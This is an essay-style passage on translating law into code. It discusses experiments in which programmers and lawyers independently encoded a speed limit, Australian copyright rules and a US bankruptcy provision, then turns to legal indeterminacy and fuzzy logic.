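Engineers who choose a following distance for a driverless car seldom explain publicly how they chose it. Researchers have studied such decisions more closely by giving several people the same legal text and comparing the programs they write. They have done this with a speed limit, Australian copyright legislation and an American law on which debts survive bankruptcy.

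### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to encode, because the program only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks to write it.

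Every programmer received the speed data and a file of speed limits along the route, but the instructions differed by group. One group was told to implement the letter of the law, and another was told to implement its intent. A third group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, along with a spoken explanation of it.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Programs that followed the letter of the law often issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Shay and her colleagues found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them.

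Some of the range comes from the instructions, since a programmer who has to follow the intent of the law has a reason to ignore small excesses. The rest comes from choices that an invented example can show. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and a car reports its speed once a second for ten seconds:

```
29  31  32  30  31  36  37  36  29  31
```

| What the programmer decides | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 is a separate offence | 7 |
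| An offence continues until the car is back within the limit | 3 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 10 mph | 0 |
| The program takes one reading every five seconds, and each one above 30 is an offence | 0, 1 or 2, depending on the second in which it starts |

Legislators who expected police officers to enforce the limit never had to settle these points. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading or two of a passing car, usually overlooks the first 5 or 10 mph, and writes at most one ticket. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the speed limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. A program with no tolerance would fine people for something they could hardly prevent.

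The researchers also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads that their own programs policed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that everyone said no except one programmer, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself. At the same conference, the researchers warned governments against outsourcing this kind of coding, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even details that look minor. They suggested a committee to set standards for automated enforcement and wanted the code to be open to inspection.

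Two years later the same four researchers developed this into a general principle in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, which roughly mean detecting an offence, deciding who is guilty and punishing them. They argue that anyone who automates one of these stages should deliberately keep or add human judgement in another. For instance, a town could let cameras detect speeding and have a person decide which drivers get a ticket.

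That remedy is hard to apply to a machine that must itself obey the law. If a car's software prevents it from exceeding the speed limit, a driver rushing to hospital can't speed and be excused afterwards. Hartzog told the conference that perfect prevention was even more problematic than perfect enforcement. Any leniency has to be in the encoding from the start, so the people who write it have more to decide than the West Point students did.

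### Lawyers' encodings differ too

The students at West Point had no legal training, so their disagreement doesn't show whether lawyers would agree. For *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley worked with legally trained coders, who independently encoded the same Australian legislation over two weeks.

Their rules were significantly more similar when they first agreed on the *atoms*, the basic terms used to build the rules. In the norm about delivery robots and dropped kerbs, for example, one coder might use a single atom, "the robot blocks the kerb". Another might split it into "the robot is at the kerb" and "a wheelchair cannot get past". Every rule about blocking would then look different, even if both coders would decide every real case the same way.

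The coders still made different choices after they had agreed on the atoms. Witt and her colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of interpreting statutes, differences in how much detail the coders included, and the coding language itself. They also distinguish *technical validation*, which establishes that the code follows the conventions of its language, from *legal alignment*, which brings the code closer to the true meaning of the statute. Similar encodings don't prove legal alignment, because coders can agree on a wrong definition.

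### A bankruptcy law in an afternoon

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams an excerpt from section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code and watched them throughout the translation into code, rather than only comparing the results. Bankruptcy can free people from their debts, but this section lists debts that survive it. The excerpt covered debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, family support such as alimony and child support, and student loans. A student loan survives unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and the debtor's dependants.

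Of the fifteen teams, five were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and the law students had some professional legal experience. Each team had up to five hours to build a web page that would question debtors and predict whether the section applied to them. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, the teams' conversations, and a copy of their code every thirty seconds.

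The excerpt combines a fixed rule with a standard. All courts agree that they must consider each debt separately, so someone may still owe child support but be freed from a student loan. They disagree on the test for "undue hardship". Most use the *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to continue for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal circuits are more lenient and weigh the debtor's finances, reasonable expenses and any other relevant circumstances.

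People who write about encoding usually recommend fixed rules and warn against standards, but most teams got the fixed rule wrong. Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. One came from the nine teams of computer scientists and the other from the six mixed teams. A typical fault looked like this:

```
ask:     Do you owe child support?
if yes:  say "You cannot discharge this debt" and stop
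if no:   ask about student loans
```

A debtor who owes both never reaches the question about hardship, and may give up on relief that a court would have granted. Several teams made the stranger mistake of concluding that a debt from fraud disappears if the debtor enrols as a student. In one pair, a programmer thought this seemed wrong but decided it was what the text meant.

The wording of the task may have caused some of these errors. The researchers asked for a tool that would predict whether the section applied to a user's case, and one debt of the right kind is enough to make it apply. One law student told his partner that after a "yes" to the first question, "the section applies and we're done". A team that stopped there had arguably done what was asked, but its tool would not help someone with several debts. The wording does not explain the mistake about fraud.

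None of the teams of computer scientists recognised that "undue hardship" was legally ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer it. Two copied a definition from disability law, where the term refers to hardship for the employer, and one left hardship out and treated every student loan as impossible to discharge. Three teams found the *Brunner* test in their searches but did not use it.

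All six law students saw the problem, but five of the six mixed teams solved it by making the test stricter than it is in court. The sixth team's tool referred people with student loans to a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a computer can compare an income with a number. Judges have discharged the loans of many people with incomes above that line. One tool asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although courts also allow small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet.

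Six of the fifteen tools were harsher than the law, counting the one that left hardship out. The mixed teams understood the law better, but their tools may have been worse for some debtors. A debtor who has to guess whether repayment would be an undue hardship might guess yes and see a lawyer, but one who reads on an official-looking page that she earns too much probably won't. Escher and colleagues suggest further research into whether encoding laws tends to make them harsher, since vague terms often let judges be lenient.

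### Why nobody noticed the errors

In the mixed teams, the law students researched the statute and the computer scientists wrote the code. The law students spent a median of about 31 minutes on research, compared with 7 for the computer scientists. When one computer scientist asked for help with the code, the law student laughed and said he was only there for the legal side.

The two halves of the work still had to fit together, and explaining the law aloud often failed, so five of the six teams wrote something between the law and the code, such as an outline of questions, a flowchart or *pseudocode* (a program in informal language). Many of these documents had gaps. An outline might omit whether the tool should continue or stop after a "yes", and several left out people with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess. In one team, the programmer also dropped some of the messages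 and branches in the law student's flowchart and added others.

Once a document existed, the programmers tended to treat it as final. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline. The law student could not express the correction in the outline's terms, so the team changed nothing.

Testing might have revealed such errors, but the programmers took charge of it and half of the law students took no part. Those students saw testing as a technical job and accepted their partners' word that the tool worked. In one case, a programmer got an error during testing, tried slightly different inputs, and said everything was fine when no error appeared. This showed only that the program could run without that error. A law student would have learned more by testing the program on a debtor with two kinds of debt.

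Most participants were happy with the results. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students would have put their tool on a public website for legal advice. Fifteen of the computer scientists would also have let court clerks use it to decide cases, but none of the law students would.

The mixed teams wrote documents for themselves that served roughly the purpose Baturin gives to an object legal language. Five teams found that they needed something between the statute and the program, which is some evidence that the need he identifies is real. A formal language would also have prevented some of the errors, because a compiler can reject a question that has no next step after "yes". But the compiler would have accepted one law student's flowchart because it was complete and unambiguous, even though it ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud and so left out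 the user's other debts.

In both teams that got the structure right, somebody questioned their partner's understanding. In one, a programmer thought the three kinds of debt depended on each other until their partner, also a programmer, looked up the section, found a consumer charity's explanation and argued otherwise. In the other, a mixed team, the law student read out passages from judgments, and the programmer's questions led them to improve the design. The law student also asked what each file of code did, and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode with "if" and "else if". Two teams are too few to prove that this questioning made the difference, but the teams that failed did much less of it.

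### Should lawyers have to take part?

Baturin wants lawyers to be "AI creators" alongside engineers, mathematicians and programmers, rather than just advisers on a finished product. Mistakes by the teams without a law student give his view some support. They took a definition from the wrong branch of law and discarded a court's test that they had on the screen, which a lawyer would be unlikely to do.

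His case is stronger where the law addresses designers. In *regulation by design*, legislators make designers build a legal requirement into a product, which then controls what its users can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. One company may make its system as accurate as it can, while another may accept a little less accuracy so that people can understand the system's decisions. Both may comply, and both companies' designers have worked out for themselves how much accuracy the law requires.

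An interpretation written into code can also outlast the circumstances that made it reasonable. Hildebrandt described this as code freezing the future. Suppose a law requires social media companies to remove hate speech automatically. The filter's designers have to decide in advance how to treat parody and protest, but public opinion about both may change within a few years. Replacing the filter may not solve the problem, since engineers often build a new system to behave like the old one. Because the designers have so much influence over how the legal duty is carried out, their team should at least include a lawyer.

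The bankruptcy experiment shows that a team can include someone who understands the law and still produce a tool that misstates it. One in six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one in nine teams without a lawyer. These numbers are too small to show that lawyers make no difference, since one more success would have doubled the mixed teams' rate.

A defender of Baturin could reply that an afternoon's work by students is a weak test. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, notes that the vast majority of controlled experiments in the field use students, and that many researchers doubt the results apply to professionals, who have more experience and skill. Escher and colleagues accept much of this. They compare their conditions to those of charities and *hackathons*, events where small teams build software in a few hours,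 and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years to refine a product. They did not require the teams to write down what the software had to do or to test each part of it. Their law students were also working in an American system that relies heavily on earlier cases, so the results are weaker evidence about countries where the legal code comes first.

The reply is convincing about the error rate, because a professional team that tested its tool on a debtor with two kinds of debt would have found the most common fault in minutes. It is less convincing about the causes. The teams do not seem to have lacked time, since they were allowed five hours and finished in about three on average. The lawyer's reluctance to look at code and the programmer's belief that the text is self-explanatory come from their training, and a longer project would not necessarily change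 either. Professionals have also released software with comparable faults. Escher and colleagues mention a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a question with no basis in any law or policy.

Lawyers can also be present and have no effect. Interviews that Escher and colleagues cite suggest that lawyers in technology companies hold back from design because they fear obstructing progress. Government lawyers had warned about the flaw in Robodebt before the scheme began. Both situations would have satisfied a rule that only required a lawyer on the team, so the lawyer also needs the power to stop a release.

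Including lawyers in the team should reduce mistakes about the law, but Lawsky's objection to programmers settling open questions applies to lawyers too, because legal knowledge doesn't give them the authority to do so. A manufacturer's lawyer works for the manufacturer, and may well look for the most convenient reading that a court would tolerate. The reading of Rule 152 of the Highway Code that lets a car speed past parked cars when there are no cyclists is the kind of argument a lawyer would make.

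### Annotating the statute first

Escher and colleagues let the teams decide how to work together. Dutch officials, notably at the tax administration, use a method called *wetsanalyse*, or law analysis. Anouschka Ausems, John Bulles and Mariette Lokin set it out in a 2021 book of that name. Using this method, lawyers, software specialists and people who apply the law in practice go through a statute together before anyone writes code.

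The programmers and lawyers mark each relevant phrase with a category from a shared list, which builds on Hohfeld's analysis of legal relations. The categories include the person who holds a right or duty, the thing it concerns, a condition, an event that changes someone's legal position, a calculation and a period of time. The team then defines the terms, links each definition to its source in the legislation, and checks its understanding against example cases.

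None of the fifteen bankruptcy teams worked like this, but part of their excerpt shows what the method could add:

| Words in section 523(a) | Category | What the team would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "any debt" | The thing the rule concerns | Whether the tool asks about the debtor once or about each debt in turn |
| "for a domestic support obligation" | A condition | Which payments count, under bankruptcy law's own definition |
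| "undue hardship" | A condition that a judge has to assess | Which test the local court uses, and whether the tool should predict the result at all |
| "the debtor's dependents" | People whom the rule protects | Who counts as a dependant in bankruptcy, as opposed to tax law |

The words "any debt" are the most useful to mark, because the section applies to debts one at a time and most of the faulty tools treated it as a rule about debtors. A programmer who reads only the excerpt can easily miss them, since the numbered list that follows looks more like the content of the law. A team that has to categorise every phrase would at least have to discuss them. One computer scientist looked up "dependents", found the definition from tax law and looked no further. A link to the source would have exposed this error.

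Annotation is slow, and a team can label every phrase correctly and still misunderstand one. Annotation also doesn't settle what "undue hardship" means, but it prompts the team to write that question down while the lawyer is present, so the programmer doesn't have to invent an answer later. Someone would have to repeat the bankruptcy experiment with only some teams using annotation to find out how much it reduces errors.

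The Dutch tax administration also has a language for the next step, RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that software can execute. It is much like Logical English, but based on Dutch. In *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, McBride and Diver arrange such projects by their impact on law, and put languages like RegelSpraak at a later stage than tools that check a draft's logic or help officials write the prose and the code in parallel. A lawyer who can read the executable rules can compare them directly with the annotated statute, which the law students could not do with their partners' JavaScript.

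### The lawyer's part of the work

The lawyer's first job is to choose a reading wherever the statute allows more than one, and to recognise when the team lacks the authority to choose. A lawyer working on speeding software might find that the courts already treat a continuous period above the limit as one offence. If the courts haven't settled the question, the lawyer should ask the police authority or the legislature to decide, because a programmer who picks an answer is deciding how many fines drivers get.

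The lawyer also has to record the reading beside the code, with its source, the alternatives and the reason for rejecting them. A later team can use a note such as "we use *Brunner* because the local court does" to work out when the code will need to change. Without the note, somebody in a circuit with the more lenient test could copy the code and never learn that there was a choice of tests.

Test cases are where the law students could have contributed most. Writing one takes no knowledge of programming, only an invented client and the answer that the law gives:

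```
child support only                   →  the debt survives
student loan, no undue hardship      →  the debt survives
student loan, undue hardship         →  a court may discharge it
child support and a student loan,
   undue hardship                    →  the support survives;

a court may discharge the loan
```

The last case would have exposed the error in any tool that stopped at the first surviving debt. The lawyer should write the cases before seeing the program, because someone who has watched a demonstration will tend to think of the same cases as the programmer. The cases are also useful after the law is amended, because once the lawyer changes the expected answers, the programmer can see at once which parts of the code no longer give them.

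Finally, a lawyer has to approve changes to the encoding, including those that look technical. A programmer who adds or removes a branch, as one did with the law student's flowchart, may change the advice without realising it. But law students made the most harmful change in the experiment, introducing the poverty line, because they thought a computer needed a number. So the lawyer who approves a change should not be the one who proposed it.

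## Why do legal judgements come in degrees?

The law students who replaced "minimal standard of living" with the poverty line thought that a computer needed a number. Baturin writes instead that formalising legal judgements "will require a context-based gradation, that is, a range of meanings". He suggests that a specialist who loads norms into an AI system could then use different levels of abstraction, which would help describe how certain a norm is in each of many legal contexts. He doesn't propose a scale, work through an example, or say who would assign the degrees.

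A range of meanings, a level of abstraction and a degree of certainty are three different things. "Bank" has several meanings but is not especially abstract. "Vehicle" is more abstract than "bicycle", but people usually apply it with no more doubt. Anyone grading legal judgements therefore has to decide what the grades measure.

### Five kinds of doubt about a safe speed

Many legal systems have a norm like "drive at a speed safe for the conditions". New York's version forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", even below the posted limit. At least five things can make someone unsure how to apply such a norm.

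Some words have borderline cases. A road dries gradually after rain, and there is no particular moment when it stops being wet. Germany has signs that lower the speed limit "when wet", and in the 1970s its Federal Court of Justice held that the road must have a film of water on it, not just be damp. Drivers can see that boundary, but a patchy film is still a borderline case. More precise measurement doesn't help, because someone could know the depth of the water to a hundredth of a millimetre and still not know whether to call the road wet.

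A word can also have several meanings, each fairly precise. "Conditions" might mean only the weather and the road, or also the state of the car. On a dry and empty road, a driver with bald tyres could comply with the norm on the narrow reading but break it on the wide one.

Reasons can also conflict. Slowing down in fog makes a car less likely to hit something ahead, but more likely to be hit from behind by a lorry. Taking an injured passenger to hospital is a reason to go faster. Two people could agree on every fact and definition and still disagree about how much each reason counts.

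Sometimes only the facts are uncertain. For example, a driver may not know whether there is ice on the bridge ahead. A speed of 80 km/h is plainly too fast if there is and plainly fine if there isn't, so the doubt disappears as soon as the driver can see the surface.

Finally, the law itself may be unsettled. Suppose a driverless car can see 50 m through fog and brake at 5 m/s². If it reacts in 0.3 seconds, it can stop within that distance from about 75 km/h. With a human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the limit would be about 58 km/h. If no court or regulator has decided whether a driverless car may take advantage of its faster reactions, nobody can say whether it is driving lawfully at 70 km/h, although both calculations are exact.

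| Case | What is in doubt | What nobody doubts | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water covers part of the road | Whether the road is "wet" | How much water there is | A cut-off, which somebody has to choose |
| Bald tyres on a dry road | Which meaning of "conditions" applies | The state of the tyres | A definition, or evidence of what the drafters meant |
| An injured passenger | How much the emergency counts | The injury and the risk to others | A decision about priorities |
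| Possible ice on a bridge | Whether there is ice | What the norm requires in either case | A better sensor, or a slower approach |
| A driverless car at 70 km/h in fog | Whose reaction time the law uses | Both stopping distances | A ruling or an amendment |

A single scale of certainty would hide these differences. If an encoder gave all five cases a score of 0.5, the scores would not show that looking again is worthwhile for the bridge but pointless for the wet road. They also would not show which doubts the car's engineers may resolve themselves and which they should refer to somebody with legal authority.

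The five kinds of doubt affect one another. Vague and ambiguous words leave more for the courts to settle, and a court can settle the legal question without changing how people use the word elsewhere. For example, once a court has ruled that "conditions" includes tyres, the word has only one meaning in that statute, though it still has two in English. Real cases usually involve several kinds of doubt at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

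### Vehicles in the park

The standard discussion of borderline cases in law began in 1958, when the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of debatable cases", and that whoever applies a rule in the penumbra has to make a choice that the meaning of the word does not determine.

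He later called this feature of language *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Open texture is slightly different from vagueness, because even a word with a sharp boundary for every known case can become unclear when an unforeseen case arises. In 1958 a park authority could have defined a vehicle as "any machine that a person drives" and had no trouble with the definition for decades. But the definition would not have settled how to treat a car that drives itself.

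Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same journal that the trouble reaches the core too. Suppose some local people want to mount a working Second World War army truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was aimed at it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger whose train is late nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger is asleep, but the other man looks far more like the person the rule was meant to keep out. Fuller concluded that people use a rule's purpose to interpret it even when the case seems so easy that they don't notice doing so.

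Hart's defenders can answer that the truck is still a vehicle. On this view, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has defended, the rule's wording is clear but leads to a bad result. Whether officials may depart from the wording then depends on the legal system. Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case the words leave open, and can show that a word in the rule has an unusual meaning.

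The exchange matters to an encoder because Hart's distinction suggests that software could handle the core and pass the penumbra to a person, while Fuller's point is that even a perfect fit between object and word can give the wrong legal result. Suppose the park gate had an automatic barrier with a camera that classified whatever approached. The camera would classify the memorial truck as a vehicle with near certainty, so the barrier would keep it out without referring the case to anyone. It would also stop an ambulance unless somebody had written an exception, because the camera's confidence measures only how well the object fits the word. To pass such cases to a person, the software would need some sign that the rule's purpose did not apply, such as a permit or a siren.

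### The same words in different situations

Context can change what a sentence means even when the sentence contains no borderline word. The philosopher Charles Travis gives the example of a woman who paints the russet leaves of her maple green. If a photographer needs something green for a picture, she can truthfully tell him that the leaves are green. If she says the same to a botanist who wants green leaves to study their chemistry, her statement is false. In both cases, the colours of the leaves and the paint are clear to everyone.

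Similarly, whether a road counts as dry depends on the situation. A cyclist who asks whether the road is dry wants to know whether her tyres will grip, so a trace of damp doesn't matter. For a crew about to paint lane markings, the same trace means the road isn't dry. The standard is fairly definite in each situation. Context here reduces the range of meanings that Baturin wants to record, so an encoder needs to store the situation with the meaning. A list of every meaning "dry" can have, with a weight for each, would be much less useful for a car that only needs to brake.

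The philosopher Paul Grice drew a related distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. If someone standing in a downpour says the weather is lovely, the listener works out that she means the opposite, because otherwise she would be saying something obviously false. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, applies the distinction to statutes. In his view, the legal content of an American statute is by default what its text communicates, though other legal rules can override this. If so, an encoder who works from dictionary definitions may encode the wrong content. In Rule 152 of the Highway Code, for example, the drafters wrote "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars" but communicated "or".

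### Surden's ideal model

Baturin bases his remark about gradation on the work of Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) tried to explain why software can work out income tax but can't decide whether the government has violated someone's freedom of speech. He argues that areas of law differ in *determinacy*, the extent to which limits on an official's choices let people predict the official's decision. He compares "legal contexts", his term for recurring situations in which people have to work out what the law requires, such as filling in a tax return.

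Surden starts from an imaginary process in which every outcome is fixed in advance. An official identifies the law that applies, establishes the facts, and deduces the result. He then lists the conditions this would require. Officials would consider only enacted rules in a fixed written form, and would ignore the legislature's purposes and general principles of justice. Exactly one rule would govern each issue. The facts would be measurable, and everyone would agree on which were relevant. It would always be clear whether a term applied, and nobody would make exceptions to avoid a bad result.

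He doesn't think that law in general works like this. The model is a standard of comparison, and each of its assumptions marks a point at which real officials may have a choice. The more such choices they have, the less determinate the context. His comparison of income tax with a traffic accident shows how this works:

| | The ideal model | Personal income tax | A traffic accident |
|---|---|---|---|
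| Governing law | One written rule for each issue | For most people, one title of the federal code | Possibly tort, insurance, contract or agency law |
| Facts | Measurable and agreed | Mostly sums that employers and banks have already reported | Often disputed, such as when a pedestrian stepped off the kerb |
| Terms | Definite in every case | Mostly clear in ordinary cases, such as "spouse" | Often standards, such as "reasonable care" |
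| Reasoning | Deduction only | Mostly deduction | Often analogy with earlier cases |

Tax is also more determinate because officials leave most returns alone. Surden reports that Americans prepared roughly 70 million of their own returns a year, and that the tax service audited little more than 1% of all returns. He counts this restraint as a real constraint on outcomes. It does make results more predictable, but an unchecked return isn't necessarily correct, and some of tax law's apparent certainty may exist only because nobody checks. Section 121, with its two readings, is part of the tax code, which is Surden's main example of determinacy.

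Other contexts near the determinate end include numerical speed limits, deadlines for bringing a lawsuit, and parts of building codes. A rule that a bedroom must have a window at least 20 inches wide works well because architects rarely argue about what a window is, and anyone can measure one. Constitutional cases about free speech are near the other end. For example, American schools may restrict speech in school-sponsored activities if the restrictions are "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns", and a program that can only deduce has no way to decide which concerns are legitimate. Most contexts are somewhere in between.

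Surden distinguishes predictions based on constraint from two other kinds. The first is possible when the facts are very one-sided. If a driver causes a motorway crash while typing an idle text message, everyone will agree that he was negligent, though no precise rule dictates the result. The second uses statistics, which can predict decisions that rules barely constrain. In a study Surden cites, a statistical model used clues such as which court a case had come from to predict 75% of US Supreme Court outcomes, compared with 59% for legal experts. A machine built on those clues could forecast judges' behaviour fairly well, but its decisions would have no reasons behind them.

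Comparing a context with the ideal model gives a profile of their differences, with no units and no rule for adding them up. This is sensible, because a context can have exact facts and disputed law, or the reverse. A safe-speed case on an instrumented test track would match the model well on facts but badly on terms. Surden's framework therefore does not support a single measure of legal certainty.

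### What Baturin takes from Surden

Baturin quotes Surden second-hand, from a later chapter by Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, who also ran the speeding-ticket experiment. The wording is almost identical to the original. In one quotation, Surden writes that the number of contexts with tolerably determinate outcomes is "probably somewhat small". He seems more pessimistic than he is without his note to that sentence, where he adds that the number is "not insignificant" in absolute terms because there are so many laws. He is explaining why legal scholars have neglected these contexts, and he goes on to argue that they deserve study.

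Baturin's inference is a bigger problem than the missing note. He reasons that formalising a legal judgement will require a range of meanings because few contexts are determinate, and he explains determinacy as low variability of meaning. For Surden, officials have choices about meaning, but also about which rules to apply, the facts, how to reason and when to make exceptions. A statute with perfectly clear words can still have unpredictable outcomes if judges often make exceptions to it, and a longer list of meanings would not record that unpredictability.

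Surden's thesis suggests that an encoder should first check whether people can already predict outcomes in a context. If they can't, a computer that deduces results from rules won't be able to either. Surden says lawmakers can address this by adding rules about how to read other rules, as the US Copyright Act does by stating that "such as" introduces examples rather than a complete list. They can also replace a standard with a rule that roughly matches it. For example, a 65 mph limit can replace a ban on unsafe driving, but it lets someone drive dangerously at 64 and penalises someone who drives safely at 66. He suggests judging such a substitute by how many real situations it classifies the same way as the standard.

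Montana made a substitution like this in response to a court ruling. From late 1995 the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its open highways and only required drivers to go at a reasonable and prudent speed. In 1998 its Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man an officer had clocked at 85 mph, because the statute didn't tell drivers how fast was too fast. The legislature brought back numerical limits the next year.

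More determinacy isn't always better. Surden notes that a legal system whose only rule was "the defendant is never liable" would be completely determinate and useless. He doubts that greater determinacy suits decisions about important rights. Where software applies the law, he suggests that its result could be provisional, with a right to contest it. That works for a tax return or a building plan, but less well for a car in fog, which has to act on the provisional result.

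### Could every legal rule be indeterminate?

Some theorists would reject Surden's starting point, that some areas of law constrain officials more than others. Pi claims to prove in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* that the rules of any legal system are indeterminate. His two theorems are that examples cannot determine a legal rule, so precedent cannot constrain officials, and that statements in language cannot determine one either, so statutes cannot constrain them. If both are right, nothing in the law limits which outcomes are legally correct, and any regularity in legal decisions must have a cause outside the law. Pi considers causes such as economic rationality, interest groups and social conditioning.

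An argument that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein shows why someone might believe this. Suppose courts have convicted fifty people for driving faster than 65 mph. Their decisions fit the rule "never exceed 65", but they also fit "never exceed 65 until 2040, and then never exceed 30". No finite number of past cases can exclude every alternative like this. A legislature could add "at all times", but people would then have to interpret those words, and any further explanation would need interpreting too.

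Arguments of this kind apply equally to arithmetic. All the sums that people have worked out so far are compatible with some other operation that matches addition on those sums but differs on later ones. People still add in the same way, and they still read speed limits in the same way. Even if these arguments are right, officials would apply "65 mph" far more uniformly than "safe", so an encoder would still have good reason to find "65 mph" easier to encode.

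The standard for a successful encoding would change. An encoder could claim only that a program gave the answer officials would give, not that the answer was legally correct. Encoding would also be harder in practice if, as Pi suggests, upbringing and professional training make people read a speed limit alike. A machine that has had neither will need somebody to supply the reading, including the parts no one has ever thought to write down.

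### Could the law nearly always have an answer?

Few academics defend the opposite position, which Capps calls "formalism", the view that the law points the judge to one result in every or almost every case. He uses "realism" for the view that the law fairly often fails to do this. Most American legal scholars are realists in this sense. They believe that the law sometimes "runs out" and the judge must decide on other grounds. Capps tentatively defends formalism for the American legal system. He is more confident that the realists have not done the philosophical work to justify their certainty.

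He considers the features usually blamed for leaving legal questions without an answer, including vague words, ambiguity, balancing tests, gaps and contradictions, and argues that none of them does so. On vagueness he accepts *epistemicism*, the view that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can locate. On this view, a drying road stops being wet at a precise moment, and people disagree about whether it is still wet only because they can't tell when that moment has come. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because it is unclear what would set the boundary at one point rather than another very close to it.

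Capps also thinks the law must guide the judge. A rule telling someone to guess the number a machine has picked at random has one correct answer, but he thinks the rule doesn't guide the person to it. This makes his position harder to defend for vague words, because a boundary that nobody can find looks rather like the machine's number. One reply is that a judge, unlike someone guessing a random number, can get close by reasoning about the case. Capps makes a similar point about prison sentences. He thinks the law may require a judge to aim for the best length even though she can't hope to hit it exactly.

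Even if Capps is right and the law itself is complete, an encoding of the statute alone could be incomplete, because the law may refer a judge to custom, foreign law or even morality for an answer. The debate also affects who may fill the gaps. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that courts may not defer to a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, reasoning that every statute has a "single, best meaning". So an agency that published an official encoding of such a statute could not expect a court to accept its choices just because the agency had made them.

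The two views also differ on what a number means when an encoder attaches it to a legal judgement. Suppose a car's software gives a probability of 0.7 that 70 km/h is lawful in a certain fog. For Capps, this can be an estimate of an answer that already exists. For a realist, if existing law does not settle the question, there is no answer yet, and the number can only be a forecast of what a court would decide. The car might drive at the same speed either way, but on Capps's view the engineer who approves that speed could already be wrong about the law. On the realist's view, she would be making a choice that the law had left open, and someone could fairly ask who gave her the power to make it.

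## Can degrees be put into a formal language?

Logicians and computer scientists have several ways to calculate with degrees, so whoever encodes a law has to pick one that suits the kind of doubt involved. The figure 0.6 can mean that a word applies to a borderline case to that degree, or that a fact has a 60% chance of being true, and a car whose software confuses the two may crash. Lawyers applying a standard also compare cases and weigh reasons, and there are formal models of both.

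### Degrees of truth

In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed *fuzzy sets*, which things can partly belong to. A road with a patchy film of water might belong to the set of slippery roads to degree 0.6. *Fuzzy logic* treats "the road is slippery" as 0.6 true, on a scale from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Philipps and Sartor (1999) argued in their introduction to an issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* that such methods could take legal computing beyond simple deduction.

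Suppose a norm requires a driverless car to slow down when the road is slippery and the traffic is dense. The encoder rates "slippery" at 0.6 and "dense" at 0.5, and decides that the duty applies once the whole condition is at least 0.4 true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives three common rules for "and", the last of them named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

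```
minimum:       min(0.6, 0.5)            =  0.5    the duty applies
product:       0.6 × 0.5                =  0.3    it does not
Łukasiewicz:   max(0.6 + 0.5 − 1, 0)    =  0.1    it does not
```

The three rules agree whenever both parts are wholly true or wholly false, so clear cases can't show which rule is right. Traffic law contains no rule for combining degrees, no threshold and no figure for how slippery a patchy film of water is. The encoder chose all three, and in this example the choice of rule decides whether the car slows down.

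The figures could come from a survey. Suppose six out of ten drivers call the road slippery and five call the traffic dense. If each driver is equally strict about both words, the five who call the traffic dense will also call the road slippery, so "both" scores 0.5, as it does under the minimum rule. If the drivers who are strict about one word are lenient about the other, as few as one of the ten may accept both. The right rule therefore depends partly on how people use words, and a survey could test it. But a survey has no legal force, and the encoder would still have to choose the threshold.

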